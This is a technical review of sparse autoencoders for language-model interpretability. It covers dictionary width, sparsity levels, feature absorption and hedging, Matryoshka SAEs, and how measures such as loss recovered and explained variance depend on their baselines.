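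Letting L0 vary from token to token reduced absorption less than doubling its average did. At a target L0 of 80, SoftSAE had an absorption score of 0.093, compared with 0.116 for BatchTopK and 0.159 for TopK. SoftSAE's own score was 0.226 at a target of 40 and 0.038 at 160.

*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) introduces Top-AFA, which has no target $k$. By Pythagoras's theorem, if the active directions are perpendicular, the squares of their contributions add up to the squared length of the activation vector. For each token, Top-AFA sorts the latents by the size of their contribution and adds them in order until their combined length is as close as possible to the vector's length.

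Accounting for the full length of the vector can take a very large number of latents. In a comparison in *ClasSAE* (2026), Top-AFA used an average of about 1,184, while most of the other SAEs had a target of 380. It explained 99.1% of the variance, compared with 97.3% for BatchTopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also say that the method tends to give a much higher L0 than most people consider practical, and that a coefficient in its loss may still influence the result. Any method that stops only when it has matched the full length will also use latents for noise or anything else that isn't a feature.

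The limit can also vary between groups of latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes SAEs that apply BatchTopK to all latents except a core group, any number of which can fire. The total L0 is $k$ plus the number of core latents that fire, so $k$ understates how many latents a reader has to interpret.

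## The size of the dictionary

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so researchers can't choose the dictionary size by counting them. A larger dictionary reconstructs activations better and has latents for rarer concepts, but it takes more compute to train. Enlarging the dictionary also changes the latents for common concepts and sometimes makes them worse.

### Lower error and rarer concepts

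*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compares eight SAEs of doubling width on one layer of GPT-2 small. Each was trained on 300 million tokens with the same L1 coefficient. L0 stayed between 35 and 44, so most of the change in reconstruction error comes from width.

| Width | Expansion factor | L0 | Mean squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
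| 768 | 1 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 1,536 | 2 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 94.2% |
| 3,072 | 4 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 6,144 | 8 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 12,288 | 16 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 24,576 | 32 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 49,152 | 64 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 128 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The first doubling of the dictionary size cut the error by 18% and the last by 6%. The improvement shrinks gradually, with no abrupt change at the common expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32.

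Extra latents also cover more concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. To test whether a dictionary covered a concept, they gave the model a phrase that named it and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in the largest dictionary the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

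The missing concepts tend to be rare. The team checked 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data. A concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so the threshold was roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. If the pattern continues, covering concepts that are ten times rarer will take about ten times as many live latents.

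Templeton and colleagues took the missing boroughs as a sign that the model has many more features than they had found. But the model might represent a lesser-known borough by combining broader features, such as "London" and "residential district", without a separate direction for it. A larger dictionary might then gain a latent for the borough, but that latent would stand for a combination of the model's features rather than a single one.

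### Compute, training time and dead latents

Training compute is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, and wider dictionaries also need more steps. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs before its error stops falling grows with the width $m$ as about $m^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $m^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. On GPT-4, total compute therefore grows as about $m^{1.65}$, so doubling the width takes roughly three times as much compute, and a dictionary ten times as wide takes about 45 times as much. Gao and colleagues expect this pattern to break eventually, because otherwise the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero.

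By the same rule, the widest of the eight dictionaries in the GPT-2 table would need about 18 times as many tokens as the narrowest, but both were trained on 300 million. Some of the apparent decline in the benefit of extra width may be due to wide dictionaries that had not finished training.

The 2024 scaling laws from OpenAI described two ways of spending compute. In the first, Gao and colleagues gave each SAE whatever width and training length minimized its error for a fixed budget. The normalised error followed

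$$L(C)=0.09+0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is the compute as a fraction of what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4. The exponent is so small that halving the second term takes about 3,800 times as much compute. The researchers called this approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs, because errors at different widths aren't a fair comparison.

In the second, they trained each SAE until it stopped improving and fitted the error to width and $k$ together. The resulting formula, given earlier, predicts a normalised error of 0.51 for 16,384 latents and $k=32$. Making the dictionary eight times as wide reduces the predicted error to 0.42, and quadrupling $k$ instead reduces it to 0.43. Dictionaries of very different sizes can therefore reach similar errors.

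Larger language models also need wider dictionaries to reach the same error. Gao and colleagues found this in models of the GPT-4 family with $k$ held at 32, and the error fell more slowly on the larger models as they added latents.

Templeton and colleagues used a similar analysis to decide how long to train their largest SAE. As the budget grew, the best number of latents rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They judged each run by its training loss at an L1 coefficient of 5, and had little confidence that this was the best measure. This kind of analysis can show how to divide a given budget between latents and training steps, but it can't determine how many latents a model needs.

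About 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, leaving roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents. The largest dictionary was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents. Gao and colleagues had far fewer dead latents in a dictionary of 16 million, so a high share of dead latents can result from the training method and doesn't prove that the dictionary is larger than the set of features.

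### How one latent splits into many

Bricken and colleagues noticed that one latent in a narrow dictionary often corresponds to several more specific latents in a wider one. They called this feature splitting, although it is the SAE's latents that split. Their best-known example involves base64, a way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

With 512 latents, one latent fired on all base64 text. With 4,096 latents, three base64 latents together covered about the same tokens. One fired mostly on letters, another on digits, and the third on strings that decode to ordinary text. The researchers identified the third pattern only after noticing that the latent responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", the base64 code for six spaces. With 16,384 latents, there were many base64 latents.

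The wider dictionary's split between letters and digits matches a real difference in the model's predictions, which the narrower dictionary did not capture. The model's tokenizer joins neighboring digits into one token, so a token made of digits is rarely followed by another. The digit latent therefore raises the probability of further digits much less than the letter latent does.

The team conjectured from such cases that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters with similar directions and similar effects on the model's output. A narrow dictionary would then have one latent for each cluster, and a wide dictionary would have several. If so, finding the correct number of features "is less important than it might initially seem", because a narrow dictionary still gives a useful summary.

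This would also explain some odd latents. In narrow dictionaries, some latents fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. A model would gain little from using capacity this way, because it can learn what usually follows a token without such a feature. In wider dictionaries, the "P" latent split into many latents, each of which fired on "P" in a different context and had different effects on the predicted next token.

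Splitting continues in much larger dictionaries. In three dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent for San Francisco in the smallest corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also contain latents for earthquakes that have no nearby counterpart in the smallest, so increasing the size adds new latents as well as splitting existing ones.

The number of latents would be unimportant only if each latent in a narrow dictionary fairly summarized its cluster and wider dictionaries divided that cluster cleanly. Bricken and colleagues found exceptions to clean division when they traced latents for mathematical and scientific text across dictionary widths. Some latents split and others merged, so they didn't form a simple tree. Later researchers found two more serious problems, one in wide dictionaries and one in narrow ones.

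### Absorption in wide dictionaries

Absorption is the more serious problem in wide dictionaries. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named it in *A is for Absorption* (2024). In one of their examples, a general latent for words that start with S fails to fire on "short" because a more specific latent covers that word.

The sparsity requirement rewards this. Let "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$ of length one, each with strength 1 when present. The correct dictionary needs two latents for the token "short", and their activations add up to 2. The SAE can instead point the second latent along both features,

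$$\mathbf{d}_2=\frac{\mathbf{f}_1+\mathbf{f}_2}{\sqrt2}$$

and fire it alone with an activation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Both options reconstruct the token perfectly, but the second uses one latent instead of two and cuts the L1 penalty by 29%. In a TopK SAE, it frees a latent to represent something else. The trick works because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". If it did, the combined latent would wrongly add the first letter.

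In a test with four synthetic features and four latents, the SAE learned all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. The other two latents remained correct.

The researchers found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents. Its latent for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". Only a latent for that word did. The "short" latent's direction included a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the S latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly as much of that information. Switching it off made the model much less able to name the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the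 latent, switching it off had little effect.

A person who looks only at the texts that most strongly activate the main latent wouldn't notice the gap. This matters if someone relies on a latent to detect every case of a behavior such as deception.

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier for each first letter and collected the words that it classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fired. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other latent pointed partly in the classifier's direction and affected the model's answer far more than any other latent did. They consider this rate an underestimate because it leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents together take its place. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider dictionaries and at lower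 L0.

Raising L0 reduced absorption but, as in the synthetic data described earlier, caused more false alarms. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. This is well below the L0 of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later favored for two early and middle layers. But identifying first letters is only one task, and Chanin and colleagues warned against reading an optimal L0 from their plots because the results also varied by letter.

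Splitting can happen without absorption. Another Gemma Scope SAE had one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Together they identified the letter well, and a researcher could easily find both.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Narrowing the dictionary to avoid absorption leads to a different fault, called hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that a dictionary with too few latents for all the features mixes parts of the missing features into the latents it has.

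In their simplest case, the SAE has a single latent for two perpendicular features, and the second feature occurs only when the first is present. Suppose that the first feature occurs alone on 30% of tokens and with the second on 10%. A latent that represents only the first feature is perfect on the 30% and misses the second feature on the 10%, for an average squared error of 0.10. If the latent points at an angle $\theta$ from the first feature towards the second, the error is

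$$0.3\sin^2\theta+0.1\,(1-\sin2\theta)$$

The error is smallest, at 0.07, at an angle of about 17 degrees, where the latent has about three parts of the first feature to one part of the second. Training lowers the error by 30% but leaves the latent in a direction that matches neither feature.

The reasoning is similar to that for an L0 that is too low, except that in that case the SAE had a latent for the second feature but couldn't use it on that token, and here it has no such latent. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help in this example because the second feature never occurs alone, so mixing it into the latent doesn't make the latent fire more often.

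Hedging also occurs when features are correlated but not hierarchical. With a weak positive correlation, an L1 coefficient of 0.001 left the features mixed, while a coefficient of 0.1 gave the correct latent. With a negative correlation, the latent picked up a negative component of the missing feature, and a stronger L1 penalty made no difference. An SAE with a second latent learned both correlated features correctly. For hierarchical features, however, adding a second latent replaced hedging with absorption.

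| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure to use fewer latents | Pressure to reconstruct with too few latents in the dictionary |
| Worse when the dictionary is | Wider | Narrower |
| Features involved | A specific one that occurs only with a general one | Any two that are correlated |
| Effect on the general latent | Stops firing on some cases | Contains part of another feature |

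Hedging is harder to detect in a language model because nobody knows which features are missing. Chanin and colleagues therefore added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it on 250 million tokens. If an original latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, its direction should shift along the new latents' directions. They compared the original latents' directions with those in a copy trained on the same tokens without extra latents, and subtracted the overlap expected from random directions.

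The experiments on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B covered widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. Every SAE showed some hedging, but it was far stronger at widths of 4,096 and below. Across L0 values from about 5 to 200, very low L0 seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but much less than a narrow width did.

The test probably exaggerates how much hedging falls as the dictionary gets wider. The score is an average over all old latents, and 64 new latents equal half of a dictionary of 128 but only about a thousandth of one with 65,536. In the wide dictionary, most old latents are largely unrelated to the new ones, even if they contain parts of other features that are still missing. The test shows that hedging happens, but it only roughly measures how much remains in a wide SAE.

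In one case, the researchers could see what had been mixed. They added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it learned to fire on web-page code that loads style sheets. The old latent that lost the largest component in the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an attribute used mainly in the same kind of code.

### New latents or old ones recombined

Leask and colleagues asked what the extra features in a larger dictionary represent, and whether SAEs find what they call canonical units, a unique and complete set of features that can't be divided further.

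"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" first uses stitching, which inserts latents from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent is called novel because it added information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the stitched SAE now counts it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so the paper uses the similarity of dictionary directions as a shortcut. On GPT-2 small, it classes a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7.

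When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the 1,536 (43%) were novel by this rule. One fired on "make sure", and the smaller SAE had no similar latent. If the larger dictionary kept a counterpart for each of the 768 old latents, at most 50% of its latents could be novel, so most of the space added at this small size seems to have gone to new information. The count depends on the cut-off, which the researchers chose after exploring the data and set at 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.

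Leask and colleagues could turn one SAE into the next larger one step by step by adding the novel latents and then swapping the similar ones in groups. On average, the additions raised L0 and the swaps lowered it, and both reduced the reconstruction error. Some of the latents swapped in resembled several old ones, which suggested that the larger SAE had combined them.

Their paper explains the incentive with three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary with six latents, one for each color and one for each shape, can describe any colored shape by activating two of them. A larger dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs to activate only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but its "blue square" latent combines two independent features. Unlike absorption, this doesn't require one feature to depend on another.

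The researchers looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the dictionary directions of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 latents and the meta-SAE had 2,304, about four of which were active for each direction. The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-SAE's latents resembled those of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

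Given only the descriptions of the pieces, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something specific to Einstein as well as its broader parts. Like any SAE, a meta-SAE is also trained to find sparse explanations, so finding these pieces doesn't prove that the language model builds its representation of Einstein from them.

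Leask and colleagues concluded that no single width gives a canonical dictionary, because the small SAEs were incomplete and many latents in the large ones could be divided further. They advise trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task, but their methods can't predict which width that will be. All eight GPT-2 SAEs had an L0 near 40. If that is too low for this layer, some of the combinations may come from the sparsity setting, and a wide dictionary with a higher L0 might have fewer of them.

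### Training several widths at once

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, were designed to keep general latents intact in a wide dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe them in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. One dictionary contains several nested ones, for example the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144 and so on up to 65,536. On each training step, the program reconstructs the activation once with each nested dictionary and adds up the errors:

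$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. The full loss also has a term that revives dead latents. Suppose that the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" comes later. If the general latent stopped firing on "short", the smallest dictionary would lose the information that the word starts with S. Absorption would therefore save an active latent but raise the smallest dictionary's reconstruction error.

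On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40 and with a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the absorption rate was 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The ordinary SAE split each first letter over three latents on average, while the Matryoshka SAE used one. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the ordinary SAE, and took about 50% longer to train.

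Stępień and colleagues reported results for the same layer and L0, but with only 16,384 latents. Their BatchTopK SAE had an absorption score little more than half that of the BatchTopK SAE with four times as many latents. For Matryoshka SAEs, the two scores were almost the same. This suggests that width affects absorption more in BatchTopK SAEs than in Matryoshka SAEs, but the comparison is rough because the two teams trained their SAEs separately.

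However, the inner dictionaries hedge because they are narrow SAEs. The smallest here has 2,048 latents, in the range where Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measured the most hedging. They argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, and propose giving each nested dictionary its own weight in the loss. Absorption adds a negative component of the specific feature to a general latent's encoder, and hedging adds a positive one, so the right weights could make the two cancel.

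With four synthetic features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers reduced the weight by a constant factor at each step inward. SAEs trained with a factor of about 0.75 did better than both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing and two other tests. But larger factors did better on a test that removes misleading associations from a classifier, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. They also found that one set of weights can't always balance every group of features.

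With a Matryoshka SAE, a researcher doesn't have to choose between a narrow and a wide dictionary, but still has to choose the largest width, the sizes nested inside it and perhaps their weights. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* adds that nesting doesn't ensure that the same useful latents reappear at a different L0.

### Does the count of features level off?

In 2024 Gao and colleagues concluded that wider SAEs were generally better by their tests of latent quality as well as by reconstruction error. For example, they looked for the single latent that best predicted each of 61 known concepts, and wider dictionaries for GPT-2 small usually contained better predictors. That test used a latent's value before the TopK cut-off, so a latent could get credit even when it didn't fire.

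Wider dictionaries did less well in newer tests. Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, averaging over L0 values of 40, 80 and 160. Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed level on almost all measures as their dictionaries grew, while other types often got worse. The two sets of results are compatible, because a wider dictionary can contain a better latent for one concept and still have more gaps in its general latents. But lower error at greater width doesn't guarantee better latents.

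A 2025 method tries to measure how many features a network uses without depending on the dictionary's size. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) calculate each latent's share $p_i$ of all activation over many inputs, and then the effective number of features,

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

$F$ is 1,000 if 1,000 latents have equal shares, and close to 1 if one latent accounts for nearly everything. In small networks where superposition could be observed directly, the resulting measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the amount of superposition.

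The count leveled off as the dictionary grew, but only with a suitable sparsity penalty. A researcher who wants to use this plateau to choose a dictionary size must therefore choose the penalty first, and without known features there is no independent way to tell which penalty is suitable.

Even a stable count may barely reflect rare features. If 1,000 common latents share 99% of all activation equally and another 100,000 rare ones share the remaining 1%, $F$ is only about 1,100. Templeton and colleagues kept finding latents for rarer concepts as they increased the dictionary size to 34 million latents, and additions like these would hardly change $F$. The measure describes how a network divides its activity among features, which is useful for comparing networks, but it doesn't give the number of latents a dictionary needs to represent a concept as rare as a particular London borough.

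### Latents per dimension

Researchers often describe a dictionary by its expansion factor, the ratio of its width to the dimension of the activation vector. This makes some practical sense because the dimension affects how many directions can fit with little overlap, but what matters is the number of features.

Using a constant expansion factor assumes that the number of features grows in proportion to the model's dimension. With a factor of 8, GPT-2 small gets 6,144 latents and Llama 3.1 8B gets 32,768, about five times as many. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* mentions theory and memorization experiments in which the number of facts a model can store grows with the square of its dimension. If the number of features grew the same way, Llama would have about 28 times as many as GPT-2 small, and a factor of 8 for GPT-2 small would correspond to about 43 for Llama. Quadratic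 growth is only a possibility, because stored facts are different from features active at one layer, but linear growth is no better supported.

The residual stream has the same dimension at every layer, while the number of features may differ between layers. If a concept must appear often enough to get a latent, as Templeton and colleagues found, the useful width also depends on the text used to train the SAE. Legal documents and computer code could require different widths for the same model.

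The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet have expansion factors far above the usual range of 8 to 32. Anthropic hasn't published the model's dimension, but the same post estimates factors of 83, 333 and 2,833, assuming the dimension is about 12,000, as in GPT-3. If 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, that estimate leaves about 1,000 live latents per dimension. The dictionary still lacked latents for about 40% of the London boroughs.

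## Reconstruction targets and what they leave out

Anthropic's three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet each explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, as Shi and colleagues note in their survey, although even the largest had no latents for many London boroughs. Researchers often quote such percentages to show that an SAE is good enough to use, but the meaning of a percentage depends on what they measured and what they compared it with.

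### The first loss-recovered figures

Bricken and colleagues used loss recovered to estimate how much of an MLP's effect on the loss their latents explained. For the dictionary of 4,096 latents that they studied most closely, replacing the MLP's activations with the reconstruction increased the loss 21% as much as deleting them did, so loss recovered was 79%. Their "extreme example", with 131,072 latents and an L1 coefficient of 0.004, reached 94.5%.

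They advised readers to take these numbers with "a significant grain of salt". They expected a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would require more latents than the last. Some latents might also be hard to interpret or respond to more than one thing, but the score includes everything they contribute.

The team also warned that a model without its MLP may be "an especially bad baseline", and considered the percentages overestimates. In informal experiments whose data they did not publish, they trained whole transformers from scratch with a small MLP and got similarly high percentages. A model with a much smaller layer can therefore score as well without a large dictionary of correct features.

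They still thought that 79% measured something real. Switching off individual latents, such as the one for Arabic script, made the model's predictions worse in the expected places. This is evidence about those latents, but it doesn't show that 79% is the right figure for the whole layer.

### How the baseline changes the score

Joseph Bloom's SAEs for Gemma 2B show how much the loss recovered score depends on its baseline. According to *Gemma 2b Residual Stream SAEs*, the model's loss is 2.647 without the first SAE and 2.732 with it, and loss recovered is 99.1%. The increase of 0.085 is therefore 0.9% of the increase from deleting the activation. Deletion must then raise the loss by about 9.4, to about 12.1.

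A model that guessed uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would have a loss of $\ln 256{,}000\approx12.5$. Deleting the residual stream therefore makes Gemma 2B about as bad as random guessing, and the SAE's score counts every improvement over that. The table recalculates the scores of all three SAEs using a baseline loss of 7, as for a crude language model, or 4, as for a better one.

| SAE | Loss without and with the SAE | Published score | Baseline of 7 | Baseline of 4 |
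|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 2.647, 2.732 | 99.1% | 98.0% | 93.7% |
| Layer 6 | 2.647, 3.103 | 95.3% | 89.5% | 66.3% |
| Layer 12 | 2.563, 2.960 | 96.0% | 91.1% | 72.4% |

The best and worst SAEs are less than four points apart with the published baseline and 27 points apart with a baseline of 4, although their reconstructions haven't changed.

Scores from different parts of a model are even harder to compare. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues' *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their paper on shrinkage, lists the losses after deletion in Gemma 7B. The model's normal loss is 2.543. In layer 13, deleting the output of the attention block, which moves information between tokens, raises it only to 2.557. Deleting the MLP's output raises it to 2.588, and deleting the residual stream raises it to 30.4.

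An SAE that increases the loss by 0.03 would score 99.9% on that layer's residual stream, 34% on its MLP output and −114% on its attention output. The residual stream baseline is also far worse than random guessing, so an SAE that reduced Gemma 7B to guessing uniformly would still recover about 64% of the loss there.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues think that replacing activations with their mean is a better justified baseline than replacing them with zero. An SAE with almost no active latents would then score close to 0%, instead of getting a positive score. Changing the baseline would not affect how SAEs at the same location rank, because it rescales all their scores in the same way. For comparisons across locations, they suggest reporting the increase in loss directly, as they did in their later work on JumpReLU.

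Loss also depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next. Suppose that the model gives "blue" and "grey" 50% each, and that with the SAE it gives "blue" 50%, "grey" 1% and "banana" 49%. If the next token is "blue", the loss doesn't change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full predictions $P$ and $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

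It is zero if the predictions are identical and about 1.96 in this example. In the comments under *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, one researcher called it the most important measure of an SAE's performance, while another noted that the change in loss was more standard.

### Expressing the damage as pretraining compute

Gao and colleagues proposed measuring reconstruction quality in terms of pretraining compute. They put the reconstruction into the language model, measure its loss, and estimate how much compute it would take to pretrain an ordinary model to the same loss. They report this as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain the original model. For GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents, the fraction was 10%. The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual formula, which uses deletion as its baseline.

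The two figures differ so much because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, cutting compute to a tenth raises loss by only 12%. Under this assumption, Gemma 2B with the layer 0 SAE would match a model trained with 53% of its compute. With the layer 6 SAE, which recovers 95.3% of the loss, it would match one trained with about 4%. These estimates are rough because the real relationship differs between model families.

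The measure requires a series of models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. OpenAI had one for GPT-4, but most people who download an SAE don't have one for their model. Two models with the same loss can also have different abilities. A large model running on SAE reconstructions might still answer factual questions that a smaller model can't, while failing at something the smaller one does easily.

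### Explained variance depends on the size of the activations

Explained variance measures reconstruction directly, but a few very large activations can dominate it. For example, suppose the activation vectors of 100 tokens have a total variance of 1,000, with one token contributing 901 and the others 1 each. An SAE that reconstructs that token perfectly and outputs the mean for the rest explains 90.1% of the variance.

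Normalisation can change this result. Gao and colleagues subtract the average entry from each vector and scale the vector to length one before calculating the error. This gives every token a similar weight, and the SAE in the example would explain only about 1% of the variance. Multiplying all vectors by the same constant, as Bloom did for his layer 12 SAE, leaves explained variance unchanged because the constant cancels. Two authors can therefore both say they normalised the activations when their operations affect the score differently.

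One direction can dominate the variance too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines models in which a few entries of the activation vector are far larger than the rest. The paper separates the direction of greatest variance from all the others, whose variance it calls content variance. The SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so nearly all the error lies elsewhere. If the dominant direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

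$$\frac{\text{unexplained share of content variance}}{\text{unexplained share of all variance}}\approx\frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B this ratio is about 890, so 889 of every 890 units of variance lie along one direction and the remaining unit is content variance. The SAEs explain 99.96% of all variance but leave 33.0% of the content variance unexplained. Across the models tested, SAEs with 64 active latents left between 12% and 33% of the content variance unexplained, which was less than 64 principal components left.

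Explained variance can also rise when reconstructions get worse at preserving a model's behavior. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, compares SAEs for the middle layers of models of different sizes, with sparsity held fixed. In larger models, explained variance rose because the activations varied more, but the reconstructions preserved the models' behavior less well. The author recommends judging SAEs primarily by the change in the model's loss, and does not present the result as a general scaling law.

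The two measures can also disagree in the other direction, as with the Llama 3.1 8B SAEs that recover almost all of the loss but leave over a fifth of the variance unexplained. The model may barely use the unexplained part when it predicts ordinary text, or deleting the activations may raise the loss so much that the damage from the SAEs looks small by comparison. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

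### Do SAE errors do more damage than random ones?

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors with random errors of the same size. For each activation vector in GPT-2 small, Gurnee measured the distance to the reconstruction from one of Bloom's SAEs, then picked a random point at the same distance. Substituting the SAE's reconstruction changed the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, about two to four and a half times as much as substituting the random point. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological because they suggested that training to reduce squared error might not preserve what the model uses.

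In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) reproduced the gap but questioned the baseline. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction in the 768-dimensional activation space, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. A random error therefore lies partly along directions in which activations hardly vary, and the model may be insensitive to changes there.

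Lee and Heimersheim instead generated random vectors with the same pattern of variation as real activations, and used the difference between two of them as the direction of the error. These errors usually did about as much damage as SAE errors of the same size. In layer 6 the two were nearly equal at every L0 tested, but the match varied considerably between layers. The SAE's errors are therefore not unusually harmful compared with ordinary variation in the activations.

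The original measurement still matters for anyone who sets a target for squared error, because squared error alone doesn't measure how much damage an error does. An error of a given size does more damage when it lies along directions that the model uses, and SAE errors tend to lie along those directions.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) builds artificial activations by combining latents. Real activations are usually surrounded by a plateau, a region where small changes hardly affect the output. The artificial activations had no such plateaus, even when they copied statistical and geometric properties of the latents. The paper concludes that real activations aren't simply "bags of SAE latents". If so, how latents occur together matters, as well as which latents the dictionary contains.

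### Errors that a wider dictionary does not remove

Researchers sometimes use the term "dark matter" for the part of an activation that an SAE fails to explain. Shi and colleagues warn that published figures for it are not interchangeable, because some measure activation variance and others measure something else. Gao and colleagues had used a fit to estimate the reconstruction error that would remain however wide the dictionary became, and suggested that unstructured noise or other kinds of structure might explain it.

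Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of the error is predictable. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and about 247,000 activation vectors. For each SAE they fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the original activation, which divides the activation into three parts:

$$\mathbf{x}=\hat{\mathbf{x}}+B\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{r}$$

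Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, $B\mathbf{x}$ is the linear error and $\mathbf{r}$ is the remaining nonlinear error. The matrix $B$ predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A similar linear fit predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Reconstructions from the Gemma SAEs were about 10% too short, but shrinkage alone didn't explain the linear error, which pointed in a substantially different direction from the activation.

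An SAE with no latents for some features would be expected to produce linear error, because it would consistently omit those features. Linear error fell as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, however, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as width increased at a fixed L0, but fell as L0 increased. In other layers it also fell somewhat with width, though too few SAEs were available to be sure.

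Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on each kind of error separately. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. This suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that a wider dictionary could learn than the linear error does. But the differences are small and come from one SAE in one layer.

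Adding more latents would not capture the nonlinear error, but that error still affects the model's performance. When the researchers added either kind of error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of the error they added.

A better encoder didn't remove the nonlinear error either. The researchers kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower algorithm that searches for a good combination of latents for each token. This reduced total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. SAE outputs from earlier parts of the model predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error.

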